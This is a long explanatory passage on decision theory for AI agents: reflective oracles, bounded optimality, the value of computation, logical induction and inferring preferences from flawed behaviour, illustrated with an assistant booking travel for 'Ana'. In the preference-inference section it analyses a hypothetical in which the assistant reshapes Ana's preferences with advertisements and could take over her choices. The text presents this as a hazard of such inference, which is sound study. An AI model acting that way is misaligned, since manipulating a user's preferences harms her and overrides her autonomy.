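An agent can also use a reflective oracle to make forecasts about a world it only partly understands. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a predictor that mixes all the hypotheses in a class that includes the predictor itself. Suppose each morning's fare is high or low for reasons no program could capture, but the evening fare always matches the morning fare. An earlier result shows that Ray Solomonoff's ordinary predictor can fail to learn even this rule.

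Kusum's proof uses a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecasts in the morning and follows the rule in the evening. The hypothesis belongs to the class because a program with the oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts. The hypothesis and the predictor agree in the morning, so they differ only in the evening, when the hypothesis is never wrong. If the hypothesis has weight 2⁻³⁰, the predictor's evening losses total at most 30 bits. The predictor can therefore give the correct evening fare a probability of one half or less on at most 30 evenings.

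An agent may also be uncertain about its own future actions. Wyeth and colleagues apply their method to an agent that, instead of planning ahead, predicts how it will act later and picks the best current action given that prediction. With a reflective oracle, the resulting policy belongs to the class that the agent uses to predict itself, though Wyeth and colleagues do not prove that such an agent always becomes optimal.

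*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to several agents. Each agent holds beliefs about whole universes that include itself, so its own action can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Agents may be similar because they share an origin, as two copies of one AI model do, or because they separately found the same solution. A prior that favours short descriptions also favours universes with similar agents, because one program can describe several of them.

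This changes what the agents do in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player and mutual defection 1, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. If an agent believes that the other will make the same choice with probability c, then

- cooperating is worth 3c
- defecting is worth c + 5(1 − c) = 5 − 4c

The agent cooperates if c is above 5/7 (about 71 percent). With an exact copy, c is 1, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which an action's value is the payoff the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. In causal decision theory, only the action's effects count, so the agent should defect. Its choice does not affect the copy's, and defecting yields 2 more than cooperating if the copy cooperates and 1 more if the copy defects.

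Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their play converges to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. They use reflective oracles to provide the grain of truth for a class that includes all computable universes. But learning corrects only beliefs about what actually happens. An agent that always cooperates because it expects its partner to mirror its choices never observes how the partner would respond to defection, so it may cooperate forever because it wrongly believes they are similar.

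## Choosing with limited time and computation

The agents in the previous sections pick the best action given their beliefs, however long it takes to find. But Ana's assistant has to book before the fare changes, so it may not have time to examine every ticket, even if a program can evaluate Ana's utilities.

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that decision makers in this position satisfice, meaning they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. Suppose tickets appear one at a time, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to Ana, and each ticket examined subtracts 0.2 from the net value. If the best ticket so far is worth a, the next one improves on it by (10 − a)²/20 on average. This is more than 0.2 as long as a is below 8, so the best aspiration level is 8. The assistant then examines five tickets on average, which subtracts 1, and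 books one worth 9 on average, for an average net value of 8. With an aspiration level of 9.5, it would examine 20 tickets on average and get an average net value of 5.75.

But working out the level takes time too. The assistant has to estimate how much the tickets vary, and with a less convenient distribution the calculation could take more time than it is worth. It could first estimate whether the calculation is worthwhile, but then it has to decide how long to spend on that estimate, and so on. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, point out the paradox that an agent explicitly optimizing under its constraints would face a harder problem than an agent with no constraints.

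### The value of a computation

One response is to treat a computation as an action with a cost and a benefit. Let b be the agent's current belief state and b′ its belief state after a computation c. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the value of the computation as

VOC(c, b) = E[max over a of EU(a | b′)] − max over a of EU(a | b) − cost(c)

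The outer E averages over the possible results of the computation. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and acts once no computation has a positive value.

Suppose the train is worth 6 to Ana, and a faster route with several changes is worth 10 if the connections work and 0 if they don't. The assistant has all the timetables but has not yet compared them, and it gives the connections a 0.5 probability of working. If it compares the timetables, it can book the better option, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. If it doesn't, the best it can do is book the train, for 6. The comparison is therefore worth 2, minus the value of the time and computation it uses. The calculation is the same as for asking Ana a question, except that the assistant gets no new information from outside.

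The value of a computation also depends on the other options. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, give an example that we can adapt to Ana. A night train is worth −1.5 or 1.5 to her and a plane 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probabilities, while the value of a coach is known. The assistant can work out either uncertain value at a cost of 0.2, and then decide whether to work out the other. Its expected net values are:

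| | Coach worth 0 | Coach worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 1 | 1 |
| Work out the night train first | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| Work out the plane first | 1.01 | 1.20 |

Improving the coach changes which computation should come first, because Ana now has a good alternative if the plane turns out to be worth only 0.25. A program therefore can't score each computation separately and always perform the one with the highest score.

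An agent that looks only one computation ahead can stop too early, just as it can when it looks only one question ahead. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever this one-step rule recommends more computation, the optimal policy does too, so the rule never stops too late.

They also prove that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If perfect information is worth 2 and each computation costs 0.1, the average is at most 20. The number can be much higher on a particular occasion, because the results of the computations may keep cancelling each other out.

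*Learning to select computations* (2017) models the choice of which computations to run as a Markov decision process (MDP). The states are the agent's beliefs, the actions are its computations, and the reward is the reward for the final decision minus a penalty for the computation used. Solving this MDP can be harder than solving the original problem, so this approach does not end the regress of computing what to compute.

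### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose to optimize the agent's program instead of its actions or computations. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine M and a set of environments **E** if it is

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, **E**)

Here L_M is the set of programs the machine M can run, and V is the expected utility of the histories that result when M runs program l in those environments. The utility function is the designer's, and the program need not contain it.

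The definition stops the regress because V already accounts for all the time a program spends computing, including the time it spends deciding how long to compute. A program that deliberates until the fare has changed gets a low value. Perhaps no program can compute the ideal action in time, but a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them is best.

Russell and Subramanian give an example of an agent with three procedures. For the assistant, these could be a quick search that takes 2 seconds and finds a ticket worth 0.2, a medium one that takes 5 seconds and finds one worth 0.5, and a thorough one that takes 7 seconds and finds one worth 0.7. The fare is equally likely to change at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the assistant gets just enough warning to book the best ticket it has found by then.

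| Program | Value on this machine | Value on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quick search only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium search only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Thorough search only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| All three, in order | 0.25 | 0.435 |

On the slower machine, no program made from these searches beats the medium search. On the faster one, none beats the thorough search.

The designer does the optimizing before the assistant starts work. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm takes n procedures with a total running time of L and a known distribution of deadlines, and finds the best sequence in time proportional to n²·L. They tested it on a simulated mail sorter that had to read each address before the next letter arrived. With 40 neural networks taking from 1 to 40 units of time, n²·L is about 1.3 million, whereas there are about a trillion sequences that run the networks in order of quality.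 At the most productive letter rate, the best sequence did about 7 percent better than the best single network.

A designer who doesn't know the deadline can run the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on in turn. If the fare changes after 30 seconds, the assistant has finished the 8-second program but not the 16-second one. A machine four times as fast makes up for the lost time, whatever the deadline. Russell and Subramanian allow for such a constant speedup in a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well in hard environments as any other program does on the original machine.

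Finding the best program is infeasible in general. A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 programs, and nobody knows which of them plays chess best. The designer also has limited time and must decide when to stop looking, so the regress still applies to her. But she searches only once, while the assistant uses the result for every booking.

Designers can partly rely on training to limit how much a model computes. De Sabbata and colleagues trained language models with a reward based on the value of computation. The reward rose with how much a chain of reasoning increased the probability of the right answer, and a penalty was subtracted for each token, or piece of text. The procedure sampled four chains per question, kept those that scored above the question's average, trained the model on them and repeated. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way averaged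 146 tokens per answer with 63.5 percent accuracy, compared with 215 tokens and 61.9 percent after training that rewarded only correct answers.

A model that saves tokens on single questions may still divide its effort poorly among several. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven reasoning models exams in which all the questions shared one token budget and each was worth a stated number of points. In exams with 20 questions, the models tended to spend less effort on later questions (a correlation of −0.48 between position and effort) and only slightly more on questions worth more points (a correlation of 0.11). When told to plan, they spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the more valuable questions. The models were open-weight models and previews of DeepSeek-V4, so the strongest current systems may do better. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026)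 reports that adding an explicit step for choosing what to work on improved the results of three frontier models in every matched comparison at its main budget settings.

### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists use the same idea to explain human behaviour. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, a researcher specifies a task, the mental operations available and the time and effort they take, and then derives the best strategy. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

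Suppose that, given Ana's experience, the plane is better today with probability 0.7, but she can use that experience only by recalling past trips. Each trip she recalls favours the plane with probability 0.7, and she chooses the option that most of the recalled trips favour. A right choice has utility 1, and each trip she recalls reduces her utility by 0.02.

| Trips recalled | Chance of picking the plane | Chance of being right | Net value |
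|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Her best strategy is to recall a single trip, so she picks the plane 70 percent of the time. An agent with unlimited computation would always pick the plane. In 2014, Edward Vul and colleagues used a similar argument to explain why people often seem to decide from very few samples.

Critics object that a researcher can fit any behaviour this way by choosing suitable costs. If Ana picked the plane 84 percent of the time, a cost of 0.01 would explain it, because at that cost she would do best to recall five trips. If no cost worked, the researcher could change the list of mental operations.

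Defenders reply that a cost fitted to one task must also predict behaviour in others. With a cost of 0.02, doubling the value of a right choice should make Ana recall five trips instead of one, and choose the plane 84 percent of the time instead of 70. If she still chooses it 70 percent of the time, the explanation fails. This reply is good when researchers fix the costs and operations before they look at the new data, but the objection still holds if they refit both for each task.

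### Deriving the Boltzmann rule

The first section introduced the Boltzmann choice rule as a description of people's inconsistent choices. Ortega and Braun derive it as the best rule for an agent that loses utility as it processes more information.

The agent starts with default probabilities p₀(x), which describe what it would do without thinking, and changes them to p(x). Ortega and Braun assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability of what remains, that narrowing in two steps costs the same as in one, and that less probable results cost more. Since probabilities multiply where costs add, the cost of reaching something with probability q has to be −(1/β) · log q. The agent therefore maximizes

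Σ p(x) · U(x) − (1/β) · Σ p(x) · log(p(x)/p₀(x))

The second sum measures in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, how far p departs from the default. The price of one nat is 1/β. The solution takes three steps:

1. Let Z = Σ p₀(x) · exp(β·U(x)) and p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(β·U(x)) / Z.
2. Solve the second equation for U(x), which gives U(x) = (1/β) · [log Z + log(p*(x)/p₀(x))], and substitute this into the objective. For any choice probabilities p, it becomes (1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · Σ p(x) · log(p(x)/p*(x)).
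3. The last sum is never negative and is zero only when p = p*. The best choice is therefore p*, and its net value is (1/β) · log Z.

When the default probabilities are equal, p* is the Boltzmann rule. For example, if two options have utilities 1 and 0 and β = 1, the agent chooses the better option with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73.

| | Chance of the better option | Information cost (nats) | Net value |
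|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the default | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Boltzmann rule | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| Always take the better option | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

The 73 percent equals Ana's chance of taking a train worth 6 over a plane worth 5, because only the difference in utility matters. The agent keeps to its default when β is 0 and approaches perfect rationality as β grows and the penalty for processing information shrinks.

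The default also helps with the problem of duplicates. Under the usual rule, adding a second identical train to a choice between a train and a plane raised the chance of taking a train from 73 to 84 percent. If the default gives each train 0.25 and the plane 0.5, the chance stays at 73 percent. However, someone has to recognize that the trains are duplicates and set the default accordingly.

To avoid the regress, Ortega and Braun suggest that the agent should not reason about its limits. Instead, it draws options at random from its default, remembers the best one and takes it when time runs out. The resulting choices are random but improve with the number of draws. They prove that the choice probabilities under this procedure and a Boltzmann-type rule approach each other exponentially fast as the number of draws and β increase together. This is weak support for the rule, because both almost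 always take the best option in that limit. With few draws, they can differ. If three equally likely options have utilities 2, 1 and 0, two draws give them probabilities of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Under the Boltzmann rule, the ratio between the first two probabilities would equal the ratio between the last two, but here the ratios are 5/3 and 3.

The information cost is also a poor measure of computing time. With two options and a default that gives them equal probability, it never exceeds 0.693 nats, however long it takes to find the better option. Ortega and Braun leave how this cost relates to time and memory to later work. The derivation therefore justifies the Boltzmann rule only for agents whose costs have this form.

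Later work considers other demands on resources. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) describes a decision as a series of small steps, each of which uses resources to reduce uncertainty. Hack (2023), in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, notes that a single number such as entropy cannot fully represent the underlying order. In this order, one distribution is at least as certain as another if, for every k, the sum of its k largest probabilities is at least as large. The order does not rank (0.5, 0.5, 0) against (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), because the second has the larger top probability but the first has the larger sum of its top two. Entropy ranks the first as more certain, much as a single utility function ranks options that incomplete preferences leave unranked.

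*A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026) presents the Path Divergence Objective, which weighs utility against a cognitive penalty for moving away from prior beliefs and habits. Hyland uses it to explain curiosity, confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, and extends it to games between agents with such penalties. An agent penalized for changing its beliefs may best satisfy its own objective by keeping a mistaken one. A designer who uses this kind of model for an assistant should therefore check how the assistant responds to unwelcome evidence.

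### Uncertainty about logical facts

In probability theory, if A implies C, then C must be at least as probable as A. The assistant that gave its connections a 0.5 probability of working broke this rule. It was certain of the timetables, which imply either that the connections work or that they don't, so it should already have been certain of the answer.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of being offered £100 to find the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that everybody accepts, so an agent that obeys the probability rules is already confident of it. If two such agents sat down to play chess and cared only about winning, they would agree to a draw or one would resign before the first move, because the rules determine the result of perfect play.

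If an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, computation can't improve them, so any computation that uses valuable time or other resources has negative value. A theory of the value of computation must therefore assign probabilities to statements whose truth the agent could in principle work out but hasn't yet.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for such probabilities in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market:

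1. A program lists proved statements, adding more each day.
2. Each day, the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true.
3. Traders buy and sell shares. Each trader is a strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time.
4. A trader's possible worths on a given day are the values its holdings could have in any assignment of true and false that is consistent with what the program has proved so far.
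5. A trader exploits the market if these possible worths, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

The agent's prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. The criterion allows some mistakes, unlike the usual standard of coherence, which forbids prices that let any combination of bets guarantee a profit.

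Suppose an efficient program generates an endless series of statements that all eventually get proved. A trader could buy one share in the latest statement whenever its price is below $0.90, then wait for the proof before buying again. The trader never risks more than $0.90 and gains at least $0.10 each time. If prices fell below $0.90 infinitely often, the trader would make unlimited money, so from some day on every new statement must be priced at $0.90 or more. The same argument works for any price below $1. The agent therefore learns to trust the statements as they appear, even if their proofs take far longer to find.

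Garrabrant and colleagues prove many results of this kind. In the limit, the prices form a coherent probability distribution. If a sequence of digits looks random to every efficient trader, the agent learns to give each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1. It also learns what its own current probabilities are. For a statement equivalent to "today's price of this statement is below 0.5", the price approaches 0.5. This is similar to how a reflective oracle handled a program that did the opposite of its prediction.

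They also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it simulates a growing list of traders and searches for prices at which their combined trades can make almost no profit. The list eventually includes every efficient trader, so the computation becomes impossibly slow. The guarantees also include no date by which the prices will be good, so an agent can satisfy the criterion and still be wrong about every booking Ana makes in her lifetime.

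### When approximation is also intractable

Maximizing expected utility only approximately does not always avoid these difficulties, because approximation can be as hard as the exact problem. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks, which store probabilities compactly in a graph, is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too.

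To see why, consider a puzzle with 20 yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions they must meet. We can model it by tossing a fair coin for each unknown and adding a variable that says whether all the conditions hold. Now suppose a fast program could estimate any probability, given that the conditions hold, with an error always below 0.5:

1. Ask for the probability that the first unknown is "yes".
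2. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true probability is above 0, so some solution has "yes" there. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 1, so some solution has "no".
3. Fix the unknown at that value, and repeat with the next one.

After 20 estimates, this finds a solution if there is one. Puzzles of this form are NP-complete, so a fast program even this inaccurate would quickly solve problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

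Conditioning on evidence makes probabilities hard to estimate by random sampling. Without evidence, about 18,000 samples are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, however large the network is. But if only one of the 2²⁰ combinations matches the evidence, random sampling needs about a million samples to find a usable one.

The argument also applies to choices. Suppose an agent receives 1 for correctly guessing an unknown in the solution, where all solutions are equally likely. Its largest possible expected loss, compared with the best guess, is 1. If its loss is always smaller than that, each of its guesses fits at least one solution, and twenty such guesses would again solve the puzzle. Therefore, unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions, every fast agent suffers the largest possible loss in at least one problem of this kind.

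These results concern the worst case, and the problems an agent meets may be easier. In a 2011 paper on Bayesian models of the mind, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued that researchers should therefore identify which restrictions on the problems make inference tractable, rather than appeal to approximation in general. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) instead models the limited resources directly, as in the derivation of the Boltzmann rule.

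Anyone who says that an agent approximately maximizes utility should specify what is approximately right, such as the agent's estimates or the expected utility of its choices. Suppose the train is worth 6, and the connecting route is worth 10 if the connections work and 0 if they fail. If the true probability that they work is 0.59 and the assistant estimates 0.61, the estimate is nearly right, but the assistant picks the wrong route and loses 0.1 in expected utility. If the true probability is 0.1 and it estimates 0.5, the estimate is badly wrong, but the assistant still takes the train and loses nothing. The claim therefore needs a measure of error, a limit on that error and a set of problems for which the limit holds, especially if someone wants to infer the agent's preferences from its choices.

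## Inferring preferences from an agent that makes mistakes

Suppose Ana has gone by train on every journey her assistant has seen. The assistant can't tell from these journeys alone whether she likes trains, prefers flying but overestimates its dangers, or has no preference and books trains out of habit. It should keep booking trains if she likes them, but if she overestimates the danger of flying, showing her the accident figures would help her more.

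Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that the person being observed acts optimally or makes only random mistakes. But people's mistakes often follow a pattern, so the observer has to work out both the reward function and the pattern of mistakes from the same data.

### Rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R takes values between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. Her policy is

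π = p(R)

The observer sees only π. To simplify the problem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π completely, including what Ana would do in situations she has never met, so more observation cannot help.

Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its input and always return π. Three pairs fit any policy at all:

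| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | She wants exactly what she does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | She wants to avoid what she does and always fails |

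Any other pair (p, R) that fits also has an opposite that fits equally well. If −p is the planner that treats R as p would treat −R, then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R). A careful account of Ana's tastes and biases therefore fits no better than one that reverses both her tastes and the way she acts on them.

This ambiguity is worse than the ones in earlier sections because it can do harm and watching the agent in more environments does not resolve it. Changing the scale of a reward function does no harm when there is only one function to consider. If two reward functions recommend the same actions in one environment, an observer can often tell them apart by watching a rational agent in other environments.

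The assistant could try to choose a policy that is tolerable under every reward function. Its regret for R is the value of the best policy minus the value of its own. If we add its regret for R to its regret for −R, its own value cancels, leaving the gap between the best and the worst policy for R. At least one of the two regrets is therefore at least half that gap. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2017, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it here to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits Ana's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. In a single choice between train and plane, if one is worth 1 and the other −1, the largest possible regret is 2. The assistant can limit its worst-case regret to 1 by tossing a coin, but it cannot use its records of Ana's journeys to do better.

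### Preferring simple explanations

The three pairs in the table look contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of it. They argue in four steps that this does not help:

1. A program that prints a pair needs only a short addition to apply the planner to the reward and print the policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
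2. A program that prints the policy needs only a short addition to print any pair in the table. For the second row, the addition is a loop that finds the largest number and a test of whether an action is the one π would take. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair that fits can be.
3. A pair and its mirror image have about the same complexity, because a program can turn one into the other by changing two signs.
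4. A reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with people's judgements of Ana's biases, contains a lot of information that the policy lacks. It is therefore more complex than the pairs in the table.

Suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe, a pair from the table takes 100 bits more than the policy, and the reasonable pair takes 1,000 bits more than the policy. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, the pair from the table is 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the reasonable pair.

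Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Including running time as well as length does not penalize the first row, because its planner runs π once and ignores the reward. Penalizing only complex rewards favours the first row, whose reward is zero, and penalizing only complex planners favours the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would still allow a mixture that uses the first row in some states and the second row in the rest.

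### Testing the steps

Program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result fails in some languages, such as one in which the single symbol "0" stands for the reasonable pair. They restrict the result to languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, are short. This seems fair, since anyone designing a language around the reasonable pair would already have to know it.

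A less extreme case, which matters more in practice, is a system trained on human writing. It can describe Ana as "afraid of flying" in three words, whereas a general-purpose programming language would need a long program to define fear. Such a system may well prefer sensible explanations because its training included people's judgements about each other. This supports the claim that the observer needs assumptions from somewhere other than the behaviour itself.

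The fourth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They point out that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. Describing this bias fully means specifying how strong it is for each person and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments about Allais's gambles in 1974, some changed their minds about which choice was rational. Finally, centuries of work have not produced a simple rule that turns behaviour into preferences.

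None of this shows that the reasonable pair is longer than necessary. Ana's policy is very complex, and the shortest program for it might combine something like her wants with something like her biases. In that case the reasonable pair would be the simplest, and the pairs in the table would be slightly longer because they have to contain the policy. Every pair, reasonable or not, contains information that the policy does not, because many pairs produce the same policy.

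Another objection is that the argument seems to apply to physics too, where few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide. We can describe the history of the universe as laws acting on an initial state, or as a single law that specifies the whole history and needs no initial state. The second description resembles the first row of the table. One reply is that a physicist who wants only to predict what will happen can use either description, while an assistant that maximizes R needs the correct division between reward function and planner. It is also much less clear that a brain divides into a reward function and a planner than that physics divides into laws and an initial state.

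These objections leave the fourth step unproved, but simplicity is still not sufficient, because the third step holds. An assistant that settled on the mirror image would do the worst it could for Ana. The objections suggest, however, that the missing assumption might be small. If the reasonable pair is the shortest apart from its mirror image, simplicity would be enough when combined with the assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. If it is not, designers would have to rule out one strange pair after another, and excluding the three in the table by name would still leave all their mixtures.

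### What other information can supply

The theorems concern behaviour alone, but an observer may also know how Ana reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice, who holds a full house and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand. But a program for the first Alice calculates the odds from the cards and calls if she will probably win, while a program for the second reads Bob's manner and calls if she will probably lose. Someone who could read the program would know which Alice was playing, as long as a variable labelled "card estimate" really does estimate the cards. Establishing this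 for a human brain is a version of the pointers problem.

The assistant can also ask Ana what she wants. Her answers are part of her policy, so in principle they too are compatible with every reward function. They become evidence about her preferences once the assistant assumes that people usually describe their wishes sincerely and roughly correctly. It could also assume that published psychology is roughly right about common biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are irrational.

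The assumptions matter even more if the assistant can change what Ana does. Suppose it could show her advertisements until she always booked package tours. Two pairs would fit this behaviour. In the first, she is rational and prefers package tours whenever she has seen the advertisements. In the second, her tastes are unchanged and the advertisements have overridden them. Suppose the assistant gives the first pair a probability of only 5 percent. Package tours would be worth 100 under that pair, because they are so easy to supply, and 4 under the second. Leaving her alone is worth 6 under both. The expected value of advertising is then 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 4 = 8.8, so the assistant advertises. If Ana makes mistakes, the assistant has a further reason to take over her choices, because it could pursue her goals better than she does.

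### Inference under the Boltzmann rule

The most common assumption is the Boltzmann choice rule, which fixes the planner and leaves only the reward unknown. The observer starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) · Π exp(β · R(choice)) / Σ exp(β · R(option))

The product runs over the observed choices, and the sum over the options available each time.

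Two hypotheses about Ana's preferences start out equally probable. Under the first, the train is worth 6 to her and the plane 5. Under the second, these values are swapped. With β = 1, a train booking is e times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, and a plane booking is e times as probable under the second as under the first. If she takes 15 trains and 5 planes, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. Her occasional slips make little difference because each plane booking cancels the evidence from only one train booking.

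A repeated error does not cancel out. Suppose the plane is worth 6 to Ana and the train 5, but she always forgets the time it takes to cross the city to the railway station and so judges the train worth 7. By her own estimate the train is again better by 1, so she again takes it on about 15 of 20 journeys. The observer reaches the same odds of 22,000 to 1, this time for the wrong hypothesis, and becomes more certain of it with further journeys. An assistant that acts on this inference leaves her worse off by 1 on every trip.

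Now suppose the observer starts with a 10 percent probability that Ana makes this mistake. Her choices are equally likely whether she prefers trains and judges correctly or prefers planes and forgets the transfer. Observing more similar journeys therefore leaves the odds between these explanations at 9 to 1. The assistant still books trains, but its confidence that she prefers them is 90 percent instead of 99.995 percent, so it has a reason to look for better evidence.

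Asking her whether she prefers the train would not help, because she would make the same mistake in her answer. Showing her the door-to-door times might help. If she then took the plane on 15 of 20 journeys, the odds would move to about 2,400 to 1 in favour of the explanation that she had forgotten the transfer. This assumes that seeing the times changed her estimate and not her taste.

In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman published *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, an early attempt to build such mistakes into the model. They and others used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to the present. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this work also showed that the Boltzmann rule can fail when people repeat the same suboptimal action.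 The approach works when the model includes the person's bias, so the result depends on which biases the modeller chooses to include.

### Impatience

Even a correct model of an agent's bias may not determine its reward. Earlier sections used exponential discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), fits people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, explain the difference using the example of a gym. With their numbers and k = 1, Ana gets a reward of −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home.

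Before she buys, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she wants to carry it out. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. Only exponential discounting never produces such reversals. Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways to act on these preferences:

- A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
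- A naive agent does not foresee the reversal, so it buys the membership and goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees it and never buys.

The naive version of Ana pays for a membership and goes straight home. An observer who assumed that she was optimal with exponential discounting would wrongly conclude that she does not mind paying for it, because her behavior could not otherwise be optimal.

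Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann noise to all three agents and ask what an observer can learn from unlimited data when it knows exactly how the agent discounts. They prove that in nearly every environment where episodes have a limited length, the observer cannot work out the best policy for a different discount function if the two functions treat a one-step delay differently. If the functions agree at one step but differ at longer delays, the problem can still arise in some environments.

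The gym shows why. Subtract 30 from the reward of both options Ana has once she is a member, and add 15 to the reward for buying. At the gym, both options are worse by the same amount, so her choice there stays the same. Before she buys, the loss of 30 lies one step ahead, where she gives it half weight, and it cancels the gain of 15. Her behaviour is therefore identical under both reward functions. But a patient planner with γ = 0.9 gives the loss a weight of 0.9:

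| | Original rewards | Altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's value for buying and exercising | 1 | 1 |
| Ana's value for exercising once a member, minus going home | −1 | −1 |
| Patient planner's value for buying and exercising | 8.9 | −3.1 |

An assistant designed to serve Ana's long-term interests could not tell from her behaviour whether to sign her up. It could avoid the problem by using her discount function, but then it would copy her reversals. Or it could assume that going home is worth the same to her whether or not she is a member, which rules out the altered rewards in this case. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows every possible reward function, so modest knowledge of what people care about may remove much of the ambiguity.

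### Forgetfulness

One can also infer the planner when the reward is known. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (*More Than Irrational*, 2026) study users who act sensibly on faulty memories. In their test, a simulated user must look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching object at one end of a corridor. At each step, the user forgets each sighting with probability θ. The user knows this and plans around it. With θ = 0, it looks once and goes straight to the goal. With θ = 0.4, it collects several sightings first. With θ = 0.7, it sometimes walks back to check, and with θ = 1, it guesses without looking.

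The observer knows the maze, the reward and the general form of the memory process, but not θ or what the user currently remembers. It keeps a set of guesses for θ and, for each one, a set of guesses about the user's memory. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that move was likely. Across values of θ from 0 to 1, the average error in the estimate fell by 90 percent within 45 steps, and after 100 steps it was below 0.01.

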